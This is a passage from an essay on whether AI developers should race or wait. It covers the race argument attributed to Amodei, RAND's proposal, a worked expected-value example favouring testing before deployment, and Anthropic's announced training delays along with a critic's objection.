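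The usual argument for speed is that a country which banned automation would only ensure that someone else got it first, because, as Vinge thought, its advantages are so great. The Week quotes a commentator who says Amodei holds a similar belief, that humanity's survival depends on Anthropic building superintelligence before less responsible competitors. But this argument relies on confident predictions that rivals would carry on regardless and that a hurried builder would still control its AI. If the future is as hard to foresee as Vinge thought, those predictions are doubtful too.

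People who want to keep their options open prefer reversible steps, such as releasing a model to a few users first or buying AI from several suppliers. RAND's proposal to prepare the United States for coming second is similar in that it does not depend on knowing who will win.

Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it and a rival does not act in the meantime. Suppose that deploying a system now has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50, which is an average loss of 2. If the developer could first run tests that reveal whether the system is safe, and deploy it only if it is, it would gain 7 points on average, even if the tests themselves used up 1 point. A rival might act first and leave the developer with a loss of 20, but waiting would still be better than deploying at once as long as the chance of this was below one in three.

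Amodei's latest proposals are partly meant to allow more time for such learning. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also said the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable, but could use it for safety research immediately. He asked Congress to make every leading lab wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue.
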